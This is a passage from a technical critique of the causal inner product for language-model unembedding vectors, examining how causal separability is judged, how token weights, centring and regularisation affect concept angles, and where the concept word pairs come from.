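One could also reasonably object to D = I because it measures each concept in units of its standard deviation across the vocabulary, which makes the differences between counterfactual words long for a concept that applies to few tokens. Suppose a token's reading for a frame concept is 0 if the concept does not apply to it, and otherwise ½ or −½ equally often. The two words of a counterfactual pair then have readings 1 apart. If the concept applies to a share p of the vocabulary, the readings have variance p/4, so the difference has length 2/√p under D = I. This length is 2 for a concept that applies to every token and 20 for one that applies to 1%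 of them.

One could instead require a full change of any concept to have the same length, however many tokens the concept applies to. Setting each entry of D to 4/p does this, and the resulting inner product is just as causal for the frame. A direction that changes a common and a rare concept together points almost entirely along the rare one under D = I, but lies halfway between them under this alternative.

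Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, offer a principle for choosing lengths in a closely related construction. They look for basic units, called atoms, in a network's hidden layers and define an inner product that makes different atoms perpendicular. As with the causal inner product, this condition doesn't determine the lengths. They argue that the atoms are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no principled basis for giving them different lengths, and they assign the same length to all. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix B and there are as many of them as dimensions, the metric is (BBᵀ)⁻¹ up to scale.

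The symmetry argument is weak. The atoms' numbering is arbitrary, so their lengths shouldn't depend on it, but the lengths could still depend on other differences between atoms, such as how often the network uses each one. The result also depends on the atoms' original lengths, since doubling one atom and halving its coefficient everywhere changes (BBᵀ)⁻¹ but leaves every hidden state unchanged.

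The principle has no effect when applied to concept directions. Park and colleagues already rescale every frame direction to length 1 under whichever M they are considering, so the directions all have the same length under every D.

### What would make the choice unique

The count of d free numbers considers only one frame. Further separable concepts would add equations, and a second frame in the right position would remove the freedom altogether. To see why, multiply the theorem's equation Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ by MG on the right. Since GᵀMG = I, the result is

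Cov(γ)MG = GD⁻¹.

In each column of this equation, multiplying a frame direction by Cov(γ)M only rescales it by 1/Dᵢ, so every frame direction is an eigenvector of Cov(γ)M. By the same reasoning, the directions of any other complete frame that satisfies the theorem's premises must be eigenvectors of the same matrix.

Let h = a₁γ̄₁ + … + a_dγ̄_d be a direction from the second frame, written as a weighted sum of the first frame's directions. Multiplying h by Cov(γ)M rescales the i-th term by 1/Dᵢ. For h to keep its direction, all terms with a nonzero weight must be rescaled by the same factor. If no weight is zero, all the Dᵢ are equal, so Cov(γ)M is a multiple of the identity and M is a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹.

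In the two-dimensional example, a second frame along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would do this. These directions are perpendicular only if the rectangle is a square, which excludes M₂ and leaves only M₁, up to scale. The second frame would have to come from other concepts, because adding both the change from "king" to "reine" and the change from "roi" to "queen" to any of the four words gives a point that is not one of the four.

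The condition is hard to meet in a real model. If a direction h has no zero weights, it is not perpendicular under M to any of the 4,096 members of the first frame, so its concept must be inseparable from every concept in that frame, including sex, language, number and tense. It must also have 4,095 separable partners of its own.

A series of smaller overlaps would also suffice. Suppose replacing two concepts in a frame with two others that mix the same two directions gives another complete frame. Then the two corresponding entries of D must be equal. If such replacements link all the frame's concepts in a chain, all the entries must be equal. In LLaMA-2, this takes 4,095 replacements. Each new concept then needs to be inseparable from only two members of the original frame.

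Either route would also test the theory, which requires every additional frame to be perpendicular under the inverse covariance. If researchers found a complete frame of separable concepts that was not perpendicular, at least one of the theorem's premises would be false, whatever the choice of D.

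## Who decides which concepts are causally separable?

The inverse covariance does not depend on a list of separable concepts, so two researchers who disagree about separability still compute the same angles but interpret them differently. A cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions is an error only if the concepts are separable, because the definition makes no prediction for inseparable concepts. Any test of the metric therefore requires researchers to judge which concepts are separable, which they do by thinking of example words.

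Park and colleagues judge only a few pairs of concepts for causal separability. The table gives their judgments on four of these pairs, followed by three pairs whose status is unclear under the definition.

| Two concepts | Words for the four combinations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Male⇒female, English⇒French | king, queen, roi, reine | Separable |
| Male⇒female, lower⇒upper case | king, queen, King, Queen | Separable |
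| English⇒French, English⇒Russian | No word is both French and Russian | Inseparable |
| Verb⇒third person, verb⇒"-ing" form | add, adds, adding, but no word with both changes | Inseparable |
| Male⇒female, verb⇒past form | No word has a value for both | Unclear |
| English⇒French, German⇒Spanish | No word has a value for both | Unclear |
| Lower⇒upper case, French⇒German | bon, Bon, gut, Gut, but the noun "Freund" always has a capital | Unclear |

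The definition, taken literally, makes sex and verb tense inseparable because no word has both. "Actress" is feminine but has no tense, and "added" has a tense but doesn't indicate sex. This result is strange, since a writer can change the tense of a sentence without changing the sex of the person in it.

Park and colleagues assume that the output word reveals the value of each concept, as "king" reveals male, so we can't avoid this problem by applying the concepts to the text instead of the word. A past-tense text about a woman always has a next word, so the output for that combination seems well defined. But that word could be "added", which doesn't reveal sex as their assumption requires.

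The literal reading would affect much of the paper's experiment. Ten of the 27 concepts apply to verbs, five to adjectives and six to nouns or pronouns, so 140 of the 351 pairs join concepts from different parts of speech. If such pairs are inseparable, right angles between them are not evidence for the metric.

### How the verdict depends on the vocabulary

The theory treats each output as one token with one unembedding vector, so a combination counts only if a single token expresses it. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so γ("princess") does not exist. Park and colleagues exclude such words and end up with 11 counterfactual pairs for male⇒female and four for pronoun⇒possessive.

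Leaving words out helps estimate a direction but does not settle whether two concepts are separable. The definition does not specify whether the four combinations must exist for every word or for just one. If they must exist for every word, the missing "princess" makes sex and language inseparable in LLaMA-2. If one set of four is enough, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" make them separable, provided each is a single token.

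Whether two concepts are causally separable can differ between models. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and that of Google's Gemma has 256,000, so Gemma may have single tokens for combinations that LLaMA-2 has to split. Two concepts could then be separable in Gemma but not in LLaMA-2, even though the languages are the same.

Some tokens have the opposite problem and belong to too many words. "Est" is French for "east", but LLaMA-2 also uses it to begin "estuary" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues write that this ambiguity adds a lot of noise, which they cannot remove. This ambiguity also conflicts with their assumption that a token reveals the value of each concept.

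Many concepts have no natural counterfactual pair of words to check. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found as a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also point out that the same name can cover different concepts. Park and colleagues' gender concept turns "king" into "queen", while the Anthropic researchers studied gender bias in sentences such as one about a nurse. The first may be separable from occupation when the second is not. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that Park and colleagues' later method for hierarchies also needs single-token concepts, so it cannot handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

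### Sadness and joy

One dispute was about whether sadness and joy are separable. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, applied the method from Park and colleagues' follow-up paper on hierarchical concepts. This method represents a single attribute, such as being an animal, as a vector estimated from a list of words that have the attribute. The critics asked ChatGPT for lists of emotion words, computed vectors in the whitened space of Gemma-2B and plotted the results. They concluded that joy was perpendicular to sadness, although they expected opposites to point in roughly opposite directions. They repeated the objection in December 2024 in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

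Kiho Park replied under the first post that the plot could not show this, because the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. Using their word lists, he measured a cosine of 0.2246 between the two vectors, an angle of about 77 degrees. According to the critics, the authors also argued by email that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. On this view, the two concepts are therefore causally separable, and nobody should expect them to point in opposite directions.

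The definition requires an output word for every combination, including one that is both sad and joyful, so this argument does not follow from it. "Bittersweet" might qualify if it is a single token. Whether a context can make both a sad word and a joyful word more likely is a separate question. For example, a prompt that asks for a foreign word for "king" can make both the French and the Russian word more likely, yet Park and colleagues give English⇒French and English⇒Russian as an example of inseparable concepts.

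The verdict that sadness and joy are separable also fits poorly with the cosine of 0.22 that Park measured between their vectors. Vectors for separable concepts should be perpendicular. Random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.22 is well outside that range. The follow-up paper's theory of hierarchies explains the positive value better. In this theory, the vector for a narrow attribute is the vector for a broader one plus a perpendicular remainder. The vectors for sadness and joy would then both contain the vector for emotion, which pushes their cosine above zero unless the remainders point in sufficiently opposite directions.

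The critics' expectation is no better supported, because the definition permits any angle between sadness and joy if they are inseparable. The follow-up paper represents the contrast sadness⇒joy by the joy vector minus the sadness vector. Adding this difference favours joyful words over sad ones, and subtracting it does the reverse, whatever the angle between the two original vectors. This answers the critics' worry that steering both ways would be impossible if opposites were perpendicular.

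Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found in *Emotions Where Art Thou* that emotions in language models' hidden states lie on a low-dimensional surface whose dimensions people can interpret. If emotions share a few underlying scales, it is harder to see each one as able to change on its own. This does not settle whether emotions are causally separable, because the finding is about hidden states rather than output word vectors, and the definition of causal separability concerns which words exist.

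### Capitalisation and the risk of circular testing

If researchers decide whether two concepts are causally separable after seeing the angle between their directions, they can reconcile any result with the metric. Park and colleagues found that lower⇒upper case was close to perpendicular to French⇒Spanish, but not to English⇒French, French⇒German or German⇒Spanish. They suggested that this may be because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, whereas English and German each have different ones.

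The explanation is plausible, but its implications for separability are unclear. The words "house", "House", "maison" and "Maison" cover all four combinations of capitalisation and English⇒French, so the two concepts look separable. Spelling rules make some combinations more common than others, but separability is not supposed to depend on frequency. If the concepts are separable, the result contradicts the assumption that their readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. One could instead call them inseparable because German nouns need a capital, and then the result would not contradict the assumption, yet an inner product near zero would have counted as a success.

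There may be a simpler cause. Park and colleagues list one example pair for each concept:

| Concept | Example pair | Does the capital letter change? | Near perpendicular to lower⇒upper case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English⇒French | April, avril | Yes | No |
| French⇒German | ami, Freund | Yes | No |
| German⇒Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | Yes | No |
| French⇒Spanish | année, año | No | Yes |

The first three examples are not true counterfactual pairs, because they differ in capitalisation as well as language. Averaging over such pairs puts some capitalisation into the language direction, which then shows up in its inner product with the capitalisation direction. One example per concept is not enough to tell how large this effect is. Researchers could test it by recomputing French⇒German from adjectives and verbs, which German normally writes in lower case, and English⇒French without names of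 months and days. If the inner products with capitalisation fell to near zero, that would show that the word pairs were the cause. Otherwise, the spelling explanation would be doubtful.

### Separability across eight languages

*When Language Representations Interact*, a workshop paper from June 2026, applied the causal inner product to many more language pairs. Its four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) form 28 contrasts, such as English⇒French. The paper adds three other concepts, including male⇒female, and tests Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It takes word pairs from a bilingual lexicon or Google Translate and uses only words that are single tokens.

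Most contrasts had a recognisable direction, meaning that differences between translated words aligned with it better than differences between random words did. The alignment was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Pairs of contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular under the inverse covariance. The paper concludes that languages are "largely separable but not independent", and that the remaining overlap follows linguistic similarity.

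It reaches this conclusion with a different definition of separability, under which two concepts are separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. It treats a near-zero inner product as a sign of this. Under Park and colleagues' definition, no two of the 28 contrasts are separable, because a word cannot be in two languages at once (leaving aside words spelled the same in both).

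Using the inner product to decide which concepts are separable also makes the central claim, that separable concepts are perpendicular, true by definition. The steering vector for a concept W is Mγ̄_W, so adding it changes the log-odds of another concept Z in proportion to γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z, which is the inner product of the two concept directions. If "separable" means that this change is zero, separable concepts are perpendicular for any choice of M.

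The overall pattern of angles is also less informative than it looks. The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs; 168 pairs share a language and 210 do not. If each language had its own vector, with all eight vectors equally long and mutually perpendicular, each contrast would be the difference between two of them. Two contrasts would then have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 if they shared a language, and 0 if they did not. Any eight categories with vectors like these would give the same cosines, whether or not the categories can vary independently.

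The paper addresses part of this problem. It notes, as do Lee and colleagues, that near-perpendicular directions can arise in high-dimensional spaces after whitening, so it focuses on the pairs that deviate from a right angle. Deviations among the 210 pairs without a common language would be the most useful evidence, because subtraction alone does not produce them. The paper presents heatmaps of the inner products but does not count how often deviations agree with a measure of linguistic distance chosen beforehand.

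Another test measured French and Spanish Wikipedia passages along each concept direction. Directions involving French or Spanish separated the two sets clearly. Male⇒female did not, but Italian⇒Portuguese did to some extent. The paper nevertheless describes Italian⇒Portuguese as "linguistically related but causally separable", and attributes the effect to shared linguistic structure. Like Park and colleagues, it attributes an overlap between German and capitalisation to spelling rules. The results help indicate which languages a model represents similarly, but they do not test whether languages are separable, because both right angles and departures from them fit the paper's account.

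### Far fewer concepts than the theorem needs

Theorem 3.4 requires 4,096 mutually separable concepts for LLaMA-2-7B. Park and colleagues tested 27, and not all of these are mutually separable. The ten verb concepts include changes such as "add" to "adding", "accept" to "accepted" and "begin" to "beginner". A word can take only one of these forms, so no two of the ten are separable. The same applies to the four language contrasts, and to the comparative and superlative of adjectives. A mutually separable set could therefore contain at most one verb concept, one language contrast and one of the two adjective forms, which leaves no more than 14 of the 27 concepts.

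Park and colleagues' follow-up paper used a much larger inventory from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. It found 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. The total of 957 is still less than half of Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Many categories also contain others or, like mammals and birds, exclude each other, so they cannot vary freely.

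The shortfall does not refute the theorem, which requires the concepts to exist but not to have been named. The size of the vocabulary does not rule them out either, because the theorem requires only four combinations of values for each pair of concepts, and the same token can serve many pairs. LLaMA-2's vocabulary would be too small for even 15 concepts if every joint combination of their values needed its own token, since that would take 32,768 tokens. It is unknown whether a full frame exists, and tests on a few familiar concepts provide little evidence either way.

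### Fixing the verdicts in advance

Researchers could avoid much of the circularity by publishing a rule before they compute any angles. For example, they could count two concepts as separable in a model if its vocabulary contains at least ten sets of four single tokens that cover every combination of the two concepts' values. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but it would be the same for every pair.

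Such a rule would change which results count as evidence. Sex and verb tense would be inseparable, so the right angle between them would no longer support the metric. Capitalisation and English⇒French would probably be separable, so their nonzero inner product would count as a failure until someone showed that better word pairs remove it. Searching Gemma's vocabulary for words that are both sad and joyful would determine whether sadness and joy are separable. Fewer pairs would support the metric, but each of them could have counted against it.

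Many pairs of concepts can be classified without such a rule. Hardly anyone would dispute that sex and language can vary independently, or that English⇒French and English⇒Russian cannot. Definitions with unclear boundaries are common in science, and researchers can test the metric on the clear cases first. The distinction between a target concept and the concepts that should stay unchanged has also remained useful. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues use it to design a steering method that changes the target while disturbing other concepts as little as possible.

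Working with the definition also helped Park and colleagues find a case that it misses. Steering a model towards animals should not make mammals more likely relative to birds, but separability does not require this, because no plant is a mammal or a bird and so plant⇒animal and mammal⇒bird are inseparable. They therefore added a second condition for concepts that lie within one value of another, as mammal⇒bird lies within animal, and proved that these directions should be perpendicular too. A right angle cannot by itself show that two concepts are separable, because the theory now also predicts right angles for some inseparable pairs.

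## Which tokens, with what weights, define the covariance?

Even without a list of separable concepts, a researcher has to choose which tokens go into the covariance and how much each one counts. Let p(y) be the weight of token y, with all weights adding up to 1. The mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors are then

μₚ = Σ p(y)γ(y) and Covₚ(γ) = Σ p(y)(γ(y) − μₚ)(γ(y) − μₚ)ᵀ.

Park and colleagues give every token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary the same weight, 1/32,000. They avoid weighting tokens by their frequency in text because the metric would then reflect accidental correlations in that text, such as one between French and masculinity.

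This is a good reason to distrust frequency weights, but it supports equal weights less strongly because a list of words can also contain accidental correlations.

### Invariance allows any weighting

The invariance of the inverse covariance doesn't depend on equal weights. A reparameterisation that changes γ(y) into Aγ(y) + β turns Covₚ(γ) into A Covₚ(γ) Aᵀ for any p, so the A's cancel as before. The weights only have to stay the same when the coordinates change, and the vectors of the tokens with positive weight have to vary in all d directions so that the covariance has an inverse. Both corpus-based and randomly generated weights can be used under these conditions.

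Invariance therefore can't select the uniform weighting. LLaMA-2 has 31,999 free weights, compared with the 4,096 free numbers in D.

The two kinds of freedom overlap. Suppose the readings of all the concepts in a frame are uncorrelated under two weightings. By the algebra of Theorem 3.4, both inverse covariances make the frame directions perpendicular, so switching between the weightings changes only D. If the readings are uncorrelated under one weighting but not the other, the second weighting gives a wrong angle for at least one pair of frame concepts. The right weighting then depends on a fact about the tokens that invariance doesn't determine.

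### The same four words with different weights

In the toy model, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The first coordinate is 1 for feminine words and the second is 1 for French words. The table gives three sets of weights for these words. The invented corpus stands in for real word frequencies.

| Quantity | Equal weights | Invented corpus | Independent weights |
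|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| queen | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| roi | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| reine | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Total weight of feminine words | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total weight of French words | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of sex and language | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Cosine between male⇒female and English⇒French | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |

The model and its probabilities are the same as before. In the invented corpus, the feminine word has two thirds of the weight in French and two sevenths in English. The covariance matrix has rows (0.24, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.21), and its inverse has rows of about (4.77, −1.82) and (−1.82, 5.45). The cosine between the two concept directions is −1.82 / √(4.77 × 5.45), or −0.36, so they are 111 degrees apart.

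The cosine equals minus the correlation because inverting a 2 × 2 covariance matrix reverses the sign of its off-diagonal entry. In a frame with more concepts, the cosine between two of them is minus their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing what the other frame concepts predict linearly.

The weights also affect steering. Multiplying male⇒female by the inverse covariance for the invented corpus gives (4.77, −1.82). Adding this vector, scaled to raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, lowers the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 0.38. The output would become more feminine but also less French, which is the kind of side effect the causal inner product should prevent.

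The last column shows that the two directions can be at a right angle even with unequal weights. Feminine words and French words have the same total weights as in the invented corpus, but sex and language are now independent, which makes the directions orthogonal again. The directions' lengths differ from those under equal weights, which amounts to a different D.

### The vocabulary also comes from a corpus

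Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, usually get their vocabulary from a sample of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A word gets its own token only if it is common enough in the sample. Weighting every token in the vocabulary equally is therefore a crude form of frequency weighting, in which common strings all count the same and rarer words count only through their pieces.

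This can bring back the correlations that Park and colleagues wanted to exclude. If the French texts in the tokeniser's sample are mostly about men, feminine French words are more likely to lack a token of their own. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training tokens are English. If the tokeniser's sample had a similar mix, many ordinary French words would lack their own token while their English translations had one.

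Common words can also have several tokens, each of which gets a full share of the weight. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists the five tokens that most strongly activate one of the features found in a model's unembedding vectors: "Royal" twice, "royal" twice and "ROYAL". The repetitions are probably versions with and without a preceding space, which tokenisers often store separately.

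Equal weighting could produce the weights of the invented corpus from a vocabulary of ten tokens, with five versions of "king", two of "queen", one of "roi" and two of "reine". This assumes that all versions of a word have the same reading for sex and language. Even one extra version of "king" tilts the directions. With two versions of "king" and one of each other word, all equally weighted, the correlation is 0.17 and the cosine is −0.17.

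Some tokens are word fragments, whose meaning depends on what follows. In LLaMA-2, "prin" and "cess", the two pieces of "princess", each count as much as "queen". Fragments can also carry part of the meaning of the words they begin. When Park and colleagues steered the text "The prince matured and eventually became the" towards female, the most probable next token at one steering strength was "em", which they describe as a prefix of words such as "emperor". It also begins "empress", so it is unclear where "em" should fall between male and female.

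Some tokens hardly occur in the training data. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models of the same family. Most tokens had similar weights in different models, but some had a similarity of zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that these may be tokens, such as "_SolidGoldMagikarp", that are in the tokeniser but not in the training data, and that their vectors probably still have their random initial values.

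The unembedding vectors of tokens that never appear in the training texts have probably not stayed random. Softmax training lowers the score of every token other than the correct one, so it still moves an absent token's vector away from the context embeddings of those texts. The vectors of absent tokens may therefore have drifted in similar directions. A uniform covariance gives each absent token the same weight as "the", whether or not its vector has drifted. If these vectors were still random, they would add roughly the same variance in every direction, which would weaken the whitening.

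There is more direct evidence that token frequency shapes the unembedding matrix. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. For each model, they constructed a hidden vector whose token scores approximate the logarithms of the tokens' frequencies in RedPajama, an open text corpus. They then removed the vector's component along each singular direction of the unembedding matrix, one direction at a time. These directions are the principal axes of the token cloud, measured from the origin rather than from its mean. The scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when the removed direction had one of the largest or smallest singular values. Removing these directions changed the scores of infrequent and randomly chosen tokens much less.

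Whitening shrinks the widest directions of the token cloud most and stretches the thinnest most, so frequency appears to matter where whitening has its strongest effects. Equal weights don't remove the influence of frequency, because the vectors already reflect it. But Wu and colleagues did not subtract the mean, so some of what they found along the widest directions could come from the mean vector, which the covariance excludes. They also didn't measure angles between concepts.

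A simple check would be to merge case variants, drop word fragments and rarely trained tokens, and recompute the covariance. If the angles between concept directions barely changed, the vocabulary's composition would matter little in practice.

### Evidence for frequency weights

Unlike Park and colleagues, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zipfian Whitening* that any average over word vectors should weight each word by its frequency, because a word vector stands for all the occurrences of a word. The title refers to Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are extremely common and most are rare. In large English corpora, "the" has a frequency of about 5.9%, more than a million times that of "isotropy". A uniform sample from their vocabulary consists mostly of words such as "skookum" and "hexahedron", whereas a frequency-weighted sample looks more like ordinary text.

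They tested this mainly on static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. They whitened the vectors, weighting words either equally or by their frequency in Wikipedia, then summed the word vectors in each sentence and measured the cosine between the sums for each pair of sentences. The score is the rank correlation between these cosines and human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100. The table also includes two tests on single words and, for three contextual models, the average over seven sentence benchmarks.

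| Vectors | Test | No whitening | Equal weights | Frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Sentences (STS-B) | 46.17 | 52.21 | 66.92 |
| word2vec | Sentences (STS-B) | 56.98 | 56.03 | 66.50 |
| fastText | Sentences (STS-B) | 59.82 | 48.60 | 69.55 |
| GloVe | Single words (WordSim353) | 78.70 | 82.31 | 80.90 |
| GloVe | Single words (MEN) | 80.49 | 84.35 | 83.97 |
| BERT | Sentences (average of seven) | 60.73 | 55.06 | 67.62 |
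| RoBERTa | Sentences (average of seven) | 56.70 | 54.37 | 67.40 |
| DeBERTa | Sentences (average of seven) | 58.76 | 52.12 | 66.96 |

Frequency weights clearly do better than equal weights on sentences. With word2vec, though, equal weights do better on two of the seven sentence benchmarks, by less than half a point each, so Yokoi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that frequency weights do better on every dataset. On single words, equal weights have a small advantage.

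The difference between sentences and single words matters here because vector lengths affect the sentence score. Longer vectors have more influence on the sum of a sentence's word vectors, and frequency-weighted whitening makes the vectors of informative words longer. To separate this effect from that of direction, Yokoi and colleagues whitened GloVe vectors with equal weights, then replaced only their lengths with those from frequency-weighted whitening. This raised the STS-B score, measured this time with Pearson correlation, from 53.22 to 64.83. Full frequency weighting reached 70.22, so about two thirds of its advantage came from lengths.

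Longer vectors for informative words don't help when measuring angles between concept directions. The single-word tests use only the cosine between two word vectors, so they are closer to the causal inner product's purpose, and equal weights do better on them. Yokoi and colleagues place little importance on these tests because the datasets are small and unrepresentative of natural language, with ratings for pairs such as "king" and "cabbage". The tests also compare words rather than differences between counterfactual words, so they provide little evidence on whether sex and language should be perpendicular.

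The results for the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa concern hidden states. These models produce a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so ordinary whitening over a text already weights words by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues had to reduce the weight of common words to simulate equal weighting. The results support frequency weights for comparing sentences by their hidden states, which is a different task from comparing directions among output word vectors.

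Frequency weights would also reduce the effective sample size, which is a problem in a large model. The effective sample size, 1/Σp(y)², is the number of equally weighted tokens that would be about as informative as the weighted set. If one token has a weight of 5.9%, this number can't exceed 288, however large the vocabulary is. LLaMA-2's covariance covers 4,096 directions, so many of the low-variance directions would depend on tokens with tiny weights. On the other hand, Yokoi and colleagues note that the vectors of rare words are often far from converged even after long training, and equal weights let such words dominate. Intermediate weights, such as the square root of the frequency, would reduce both problems, but the choice of exponent would be arbitrary.

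More recently, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) compared several ways of computing the covariance of the unembedding vectors in 17 language models. Their paper, *Concepts Whisper*, studies how to transfer concepts between languages. They took concept directions from the models' hidden states and measured whether these lie mostly along the high-variance or low-variance axes of the unembedding vectors. Their measure, the Gini deviation, is zero if a direction's squared length is distributed across the axes in proportion to variance, and negative if the low-variance axes have more than their proportional share.

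| Tokens | Weights | Mean not subtracted | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language subset | Equal | −0.275 | −0.288 |
| Language subset | Frequency | −0.350 | −0.367 |
| Full vocabulary | Equal | −0.274 | −0.271 |

Changing the weights has a much larger effect than changing the token set or subtracting the mean. Acharya and colleagues stress that the sign stays the same, and they reasonably take this as evidence that weighting rare tokens equally did not create their result. However, the angles can still change when the sign does not. The measure also becomes more negative for random directions when the variances are more unequal, so part of the change under frequency weights may reflect the shape of the token cloud rather than the concepts.

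None of these experiments compares the angles between separable concepts under equal weights and under frequency weights. The comparison would need only a model's unembedding matrix, Park and colleagues' word pairs and a table of token frequencies. Later work with the causal inner product has mostly kept equal weights. *Toward a Flexible Framework* draws rows of the matrix uniformly, and *When Language Representations Interact* takes the covariance over the vocabulary. The weights could also come from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens.

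### Centring

By default, Acharya and colleagues use the average of γ(y)γ(y)ᵀ without subtracting the mean μ, so their matrix equals the covariance plus μμᵀ. They acknowledge that Park and colleagues use the centred version and report that centring leaves their own result essentially unchanged.

However, failing to subtract the mean can greatly change the angles between concepts. In the toy model with equal weights, the uncentred matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Its inverse gives male⇒female and English⇒French a cosine of −0.5, so they are 120 degrees apart. Subtracting ½ from every coordinate of every token changes no probability, but it moves the mean to the origin, and the same calculation then gives 90 degrees. The uncentred matrix fails the basic test of invariance because it depends on the arbitrary vector β.

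*When Language Representations Interact* defines its whitened vectors as Cov(γ)^(−1/2)γ(y), without first subtracting the mean μ. This omission doesn't affect concept directions, because each one is a difference between two token vectors and the mean cancels. The mean would not cancel for a vector that represents a single attribute, such as being an animal.

Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so Park and colleagues suggest that its origin may be meaningful. Adding β to all of these vectors would change the model's input vectors as well as its output vectors, so the result would no longer be an exact rewriting of the model. The invariance argument for centring is therefore weaker for models like Gemma. The derivation still requires a centred matrix, though, because it assumes that readings are uncorrelated, and correlation is defined by deviations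 from the mean.

### Restricting the tokens

Using only one language's tokens gives all other tokens a weight of zero. This is as invariant as any other weighting, but it can remove the variation needed to define a concept's length. With only "king" and "queen", the covariance in the toy model has rows (0.25, 0) and (0, 0). Both tokens are in the same language, so the matrix has no inverse and English⇒French has no defined length.

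If the covariance were computed from real English tokens alone, the variance along English⇒French would probably not be zero, but it could be small. The inverse covariance would then make that direction very long, even though the difference between "king" and "roi" had not changed. Comparing languages therefore requires tokens from every language being compared.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studies words from WordNet, but it centres and whitens the full vocabulary of 256,128 tokens before selecting those words. Selecting them first would give a different covariance and, in general, different angles.

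### Adding a constant before inversion

A covariance matrix is ill-conditioned if its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, is large. Acharya and colleagues list condition numbers from about 2,600 for Qwen3-0.6B to 284,000 for Mistral-7B. Whitening divides by the square root of the variance, so at 284,000 it stretches the direction with the least variance about 530 times as much as the direction with the most. Small errors along low-variance directions can then have a large effect on angles.

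Researchers commonly add a constant τ to every diagonal entry and use M = (Cov(γ) + τI)⁻¹. This limits how much M stretches low-variance directions and guarantees an inverse even for a subset with fewer tokens than dimensions. Acharya and colleagues use τ = 0.1 by default, with their uncentred matrix. Inverting the covariance of the full vocabulary is rarely a problem, since double-precision arithmetic can handle a condition number of 284,000. In that case, the choice of τ mainly reflects how far the researcher trusts the low-variance directions.

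Adding τI also brings back the dependence on coordinates. The identity matrix doesn't change when a reparameterisation changes the vectors, so the A's no longer cancel. With τ = 0.1 and equal weights, the angle between male⇒female and English⇒French is still 90 degrees in the original version of the toy model. In the rewritten version, where the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), their cosine under the regularised metric is 0.25, which is an angle of about 75 degrees. As τ grows, M approaches a multiple of the identity and the geometry becomes Euclidean. The τ needed for this depends on the scale of the token vectors, so 0.1 can be negligible in one model and dominant in another.

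For a subset of tokens, one can guarantee an inverse without this problem by adding a small multiple of the full vocabulary's covariance instead of τI. The full covariance changes along with the vectors, so every version of the model gives the same angles, but one still has to choose the multiple.

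## How much does a concept direction depend on the word pairs?

The tokens and their weights determine the matrix M, but the angle between two concept directions also depends on the word pairs used to compute each direction. Two researchers with the same model and the same M can still get different angles if they choose different word pairs.

Park and colleagues estimate the direction as the mean of the pair differences:

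γ̃ = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))],

where yᵢ(0) and yᵢ(1) are the two words of pair i and n is the number of pairs. They then divide γ̃ by its length under the causal inner product, √(γ̃ᵀMγ̃), so that every concept direction has length 1. After this step, the inner product of two concept directions equals their cosine.

### Where the pairs come from

Most of the lists come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of word pairs for evaluating analogies. According to the main text, 22 of the 27 concepts come from BATS, but according to the appendix, only 18 do. The country⇒capital pairs come from a public file of world capitals, and ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for the other eight concepts, including all four language contrasts. Park and colleagues also used a bilingual lexicon, but only to choose test texts for another experiment.

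| Concept | Example pair | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | ChatGPT-4 | 4 |
| Adjective⇒"un-" form | able, unable | BATS | 5 |
| Verb⇒"-able" form | accept, acceptable | BATS | 6 |
| Male⇒female | actor, actress | BATS | 11 |
| Thing⇒part | bus, seats | BATS | 13 |
| Country⇒capital | Austria, Vienna | File of capitals | 15 |
| Thing⇒colour | ant, black | BATS | 21 |
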